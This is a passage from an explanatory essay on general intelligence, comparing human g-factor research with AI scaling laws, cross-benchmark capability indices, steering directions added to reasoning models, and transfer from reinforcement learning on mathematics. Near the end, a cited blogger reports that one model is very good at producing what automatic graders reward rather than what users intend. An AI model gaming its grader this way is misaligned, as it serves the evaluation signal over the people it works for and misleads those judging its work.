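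It is also unclear whether the training changed working memory at all. Players became much better at n-back, but *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* found only a small improvement in working memory in general. Players may have learned tricks for the game. An experiment that barely changes working memory cannot show what a large change would do, so the results count against n-back as a training method much more than against working memory as a cause of intelligence.

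In the Scottish study, education seemed to affect particular skills directly, which fits an account of general intelligence with many parts better than one with a single cause. The programme for premature babies raised g. That could reflect a single cause, but improving language, memory and attention separately would also raise g.

Iodine cannot settle the question either, even though it has the broadest effect of all. In Spearman's model, raising g by d raises each test score by λd, where λ is the test's loading. In Thomson's model, a test that uses a proportion p of the mind's N independent elements has a loading of √p. Suppose a nutrient improves every element by a small amount c, measured in standard deviations.

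1. The test score is the sum of pN elements, so it rises by pNc.
2. The standard deviation of that sum is √(pN).
3. The gain in standard deviations is therefore pNc/√(pN), which equals √p × c√N.

This is the loading multiplied by the same number for every test, as in Spearman's model with d = c√N. A researcher who found that a nutrient raised scores in proportion to each test's loading could not tell whether it had improved one general ability or a thousand small ones.

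## Whether general ability can be located and raised in trained AI models

More training is the best candidate for raising general ability in an AI model. It could improve many abilities without anyone working on each one. Engineers also have an advantage over psychologists studying people, because they can retrain a model with one thing changed and read or alter any number inside it.

### Scaling laws

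A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. If the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and developers try to reduce the average loss over all tokens. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind measured how this average depends on the amount of training. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (connection weights), on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the results with a formula of a kind that developers call a scaling law:

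L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a text will continue.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a network of limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from stopping after a limited amount of text.

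The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They describe the models of 2022, and a developer today would fit new ones. DeepMind's test case was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The two terms added to E come to 0.0835 and 0.1632, which gives a loss of about 1.937. The table shows the formula's predictions for larger versions.

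| Change to Chinchilla | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.937 |
| Twice the parameters | 1.919 |
| Twice the text | 1.908 |
| Twice the parameters and twice the text | 1.890 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling both N and D takes four times as much computing. The loss then falls by 0.046, or 2.4%. Because the loss is a logarithm, this small drop means that, over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model would typically give the correct text about 100 times the probability that the smaller one gave it.

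Each further improvement takes more computing. Halving the part of Chinchilla's loss that lies above E would take about 100 times as much. The constants are also less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from the paper's graphs. With their constants, doubling both quantities would reduce the loss by 0.034 instead of 0.046.

Predicting text takes many kinds of knowledge, which is why a lower loss brings gains on many tasks. A model needs some geography to continue "the capital of Norway is" and arithmetic to continue "37 + 5 =". Identifying the culprit helps it predict the text near the end of a detective story. Training adjusts the same set of weights for all of these texts, so the model can improve in many subjects at once.

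However, a fall in the average loss can be spread unevenly across the text. If a tenth of the text were in Spanish, and the loss fell by 0.46 on the Spanish text and stayed the same on everything else, the overall loss would still fall by 0.046. The formula predicts only the total improvement, so somebody has to test the model to find out which tasks benefited.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether a smaller model trained on more text would do better with the same amount of computing. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Their model, Chinchilla, used about the same amount of computing, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics, it scored 67.5%, more than seven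 points above Gopher, although nobody had worked on law or physics separately. This comes close to a proper intervention, since the researchers changed the balance between text and model size and kept the computing fixed.

Researchers still use the formula. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits it to models that generate text by gradually filling in a whole passage, and concludes that these models need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's recipe prescribes. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants while looking for a cheaper way to choose which models to train.

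More training is therefore a way to raise general ability, though an expensive one with diminishing returns. The scaling law does not explain what changes inside the model. A bigger network might have one better general procedure or room for more separate modules of the kind Hanson described, and either could reduce the loss.

### Whether one number summarises a model's ability

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as we would expect if more training improves nearly everything. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. They declined to call this factor artificial general intelligence, because the tests were more alike than those psychologists give to people,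 which inflates the figure.

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variance in AI models' scores on a set of standard tests. Within each family of models, scores on this component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used in training.

Later studies have reported figures from 50% to 90%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests, and attributes this partly to a flaw in the tests, many of which measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five tests. Studies also disagree about whether there are one, two or three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this mainly to changes in which models researchers compared.

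Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, publishes the best-known single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which puts models and tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula for a model's expected score on a test:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − d))).

Here C is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on the test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. On a test with d = 155 and s = 0.2, a model with C = 150 should score 27% and one with C = 167 should score 92%. Epoch's statisticians fit C, d and s to the scores they have.

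OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index because Epoch chose that value to fix the scale. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch compares the index to an IQ score and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. A highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examines what this number leaves out. The first component accounted for about half the variance in scores, and every test had a positive weight on it. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

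The analysis describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Test scores look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch counts the second component as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's concentration on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

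Epoch AI's follow-up, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026), reports that the pattern had weakened. Claude models still did better at software engineering than their overall index predicted, but two recent ones were within a point of the prediction in mathematics. Claude models have also improved quickly on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. On its hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic may have worked specifically on mathematics, which would fit the contingent world. But Fable 5's overall index was also about 12 points higher than Opus 4.5's, so a general improvement could explain some of the change.

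### What a factor across models can and cannot locate

A general factor in models' scores may reflect how much training each model had, in which case it need not correspond to any part inside a model. Suppose a model's score on each test is

score = c + u.

Suppose a model's score on each test is c + u, where c depends only on the amount of computing used to train the model, and u is a skill specific to that test and unrelated to the u for any other test. If c has a standard deviation of 2 across models and each u has a standard deviation of 1, any two tests correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A statistician would find a strong general factor. But among models trained with the same amount of computing, c is the same and the correlation is zero.

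Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own data. The median correlation between its tests is 0.73, and tests in different fields correlate nearly as strongly as tests in the same field. But general capability rises with both training compute and release date. One set of results runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Test scores may correlate less when only recent models are compared.

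The factor could still point to something engineers can change. In the example, raising c, the amount of training, improves every score. But c describes how the developer made the model, and a search inside the finished network would find only the separate skills. To learn whether the factor reflects more than the amount of training, researchers would have to compare models trained by the same amount, or examine the networks' internal workings.

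### Adding directions to a model's internal states

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. Developers make one by further training a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. In distillation, the model learns to imitate worked solutions written by a stronger model.

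In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied what this further training adds. They took nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it, and tried to rebuild the difference between the two from a few simple parts.

1. They collected the reasoning model's internal activity for each sentence of its working, and trained a small network to sort the sentences into between 5 and 15 categories. The kinds of step they had in mind included checking a result, going back to try another approach, and setting a smaller goal.
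2. For each category, they looked for a direction in the base model, meaning a list of numbers that somebody can add to its internal activity at one layer. They adjusted each direction until adding it made the base model more likely to choose the token that the reasoning model would have chosen.
3. They then let the base model write an answer, with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two models agreed on the next token, nothing was added.
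4. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's internal activity determined the category, and the program added that category's direction to the base model. Another small network set the strength.

The measure of success was the share of the gap between the two models that this hybrid closed. On a test of school mathematics problems, for example, one base model scored 69.5%, the reasoning model made from it scored 97.2%, and the hybrid scored 95.5%, closing about 94% of the gap. The table shows results on harder problems for three reasoning models made from the same 32-billion-parameter base model and one made from a smaller base model.

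| Reasoning model | How developers trained it | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

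On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the kinds of reasoning step the base model already has. They think distillation teaches new steps, but accept that their method may have failed to find the right directions in distilled models.

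They also ran controls on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, where the full method closed about 77% of the gap.

| What they changed | Share of gap closed, small model | Share of gap closed, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions instead of the ones they had found | −28% | −13% |
| The right directions, at random points in the text | −8% | 28% |

Choosing the category at random closed only 20 to 28% of the gap. These controls are convincing evidence that the particular directions mattered and that arbitrary disturbances to the model do not help. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the program changed only about 5 to 12% of the tokens, too few to have determined the answers word by word.

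But the hybrid depends on a finished reasoning model, which runs the whole time and determines where to intervene and in which category, so it is not a base model with its general ability raised. An engineer who has the reasoning model could use that model instead. The experiment also found several directions that each helped at certain moments, not a single direction for general intelligence, which would have helped almost everywhere. All three sets of problems were mathematical, and Venhoff and colleagues say that their categories are biased towards mathematics.

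In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward and colleagues (2025) used a base model's activity to calculate a direction associated with backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another. Adding this direction to a reasoning model distilled from the same base made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. This fits Venhoff's conclusion that distillation changes more than timing. Trying to locate general ability by looking for a direction associated with good reasoning could therefore mislead, because such a direction may have no effect until other parts of the model respond to it.

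### Raising ability or releasing it

If a base model can already take the right steps, further training may only bring out an ability it gained in earlier training. One test is to give the base model many attempts at the same problem. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise that success rate to 60% without making any new problem solvable.

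In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that although the models they trained by reinforcement learning did better than base models on a single attempt, the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. But a team at Nvidia found the same year that longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems that its base model never solved.

Evidence from training across subjects also suggests that reinforcement learning releases ability the base model already has. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved substantially at mathematics, programming and science even when the reinforcement learning was on other subjects. The text used to train base models covers these three subjects heavily, and subjects with less coverage were hard to improve without training on them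 directly.

The distinction between releasing an existing ability and adding a new one matters less than it first seems to, because knowing when to do something is a large part of being able to do it. A chess grandmaster knows no more moves than a beginner, but we would still say that training gave the grandmaster new ability. Similarly, a long proof might need 50 steps in the right order. If a model chose each step correctly 80% of the time, it would complete the proof in about one attempt in 70,000, and at 99% it would succeed in 61% of attempts. Choosing better among familiar steps can therefore let a model solve problems that it could not solve in practice before.

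The distinction does matter to an engineer who wants to know where the ability came from. Reinforcement learning cannot replace earlier training on text if it mostly draws on what the model learned there, and a poor base model will limit its results.

### Whether training on mathematics improves other tasks

Reinforcement learning is easiest in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. If this training raised general ability, a model trained on mathematics should also get better at law or planning. Memory training in people failed a similar test, and results for AI models are mixed.

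Some results are encouraging. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared many existing models that developers had trained further on mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning tended to do much better on other tasks than those trained to imitate worked solutions, which often became worse at tasks they could do before. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

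In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), researchers trained models separately on mathematics, programming, and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and finance. Training on mathematics or programming helped with both, but not with the knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on law or finance helped little with other knowledge-heavy subjects but did help with mathematics and programming.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) is more negative. The models it tested steadily improved at unseen mathematics problems, from school level to competitions, but gained very little in programming and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles that involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues.

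*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that training two small models on mathematics left their general reasoning and programming scores the same or slightly higher. This result is better evidence that the training did no harm than it is for the paper's conclusion that reasoning patterns transfer effectively.

These experiments suggest that the gains carry over mainly to tasks that need similar steps. In the study of training across subjects, training in other fields improved results on the easier tests in each field but barely helped with competition mathematics and the harder programming tests. This pattern looks more like the result of overlap between tasks than of an increase in one general ability.

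Most of the experiments are more than a year old, and they used models far smaller than the best current ones. Companies now train their largest models on many kinds of task together, and perhaps a wide enough mixture produces a general improvement that training on mathematics alone does not. But their spending suggests that they do not rely on this. Epoch notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training material for particular industries. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the conventions of fields like law, sales and accounting, and it offers lawyers a separate configuration that scores higher still on legal work.

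### Uneven abilities in current models

GPT-6.2 Astra also shows how uneven a strong model can be. OpenAI reports that it scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work and 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional tasks. On a test of legal assignments, the model's pass rate was more than double that of Claude Fable 5.2. These are OpenAI's own figures, on tests it chose to publish.

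The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that the model solves extremely hard problems, but reports that it has great trouble working out what users want. He says most feedback on the model has been negative, and that it is very good at producing what an automatic grader will reward, which may not be what the user intended. Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

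Users' complaints are less systematic than test scores, but both can be accurate. The legal test gives the model a detailed brief, so it does not measure how well the model handles vague requests. The model's ability to interpret them could easily fall behind if a company trains it on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel called this kind of profile strange intelligence. It counts against the idea that a single ability governs everything a model does, since such an ability would have raised both skills. It doesn't count against hooks, because more training could raise many abilities at once and still leave the profile uneven if they started at different levels and rose at different speeds.

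### Where an engineer can intervene

Training compute, data, the learning procedure and the time a model spends reasoning can all affect performance on many tasks at once. They differ in how wide a range of tasks they affect and in who can change them.

Training data raises a model's general ability mainly when added in bulk. A trillion more tokens of varied text should help with most subjects, whereas a collection of tax rulings will help mostly with tax.

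The case for the learning procedure rests largely on reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, while the best models without this kind of reasoning have gained about 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the index, the length of task that models can complete, and mathematics. Reasoning models seem to have caused the acceleration. But these models also spend longer on each answer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of their training from that of the extra time. Many of the tests behind the index are also in mathematics, science or programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

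A user can adjust only how long a finished model spends reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index at its maximum effort setting, but only ties with its rivals at the setting below. More reasoning does not always help. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, when the software discarded its hidden reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all. Extra time also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned and cannot look up.

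None of these methods lets engineers edit general ability directly. Engineers who double the training text do not need to know which weights will carry the improvement, and at present nobody could identify them. They get better results by training a new model or by letting the existing one compute for longer.

The steering experiments come closest to direct editing, because they improve a model's answers by changing particular numbers inside it. Venhoff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a very small change to a model's weights recovered 73 to 90% of a reasoning model's performance. To show that such a change edits general ability, researchers would have to find it using one kind of task, such as mathematics, and apply it without guidance from a better model. They would also have to test whether it improved unrelated tasks, such as translation, legal analysis and understanding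 vague requests, and compare it with random changes of the same size.
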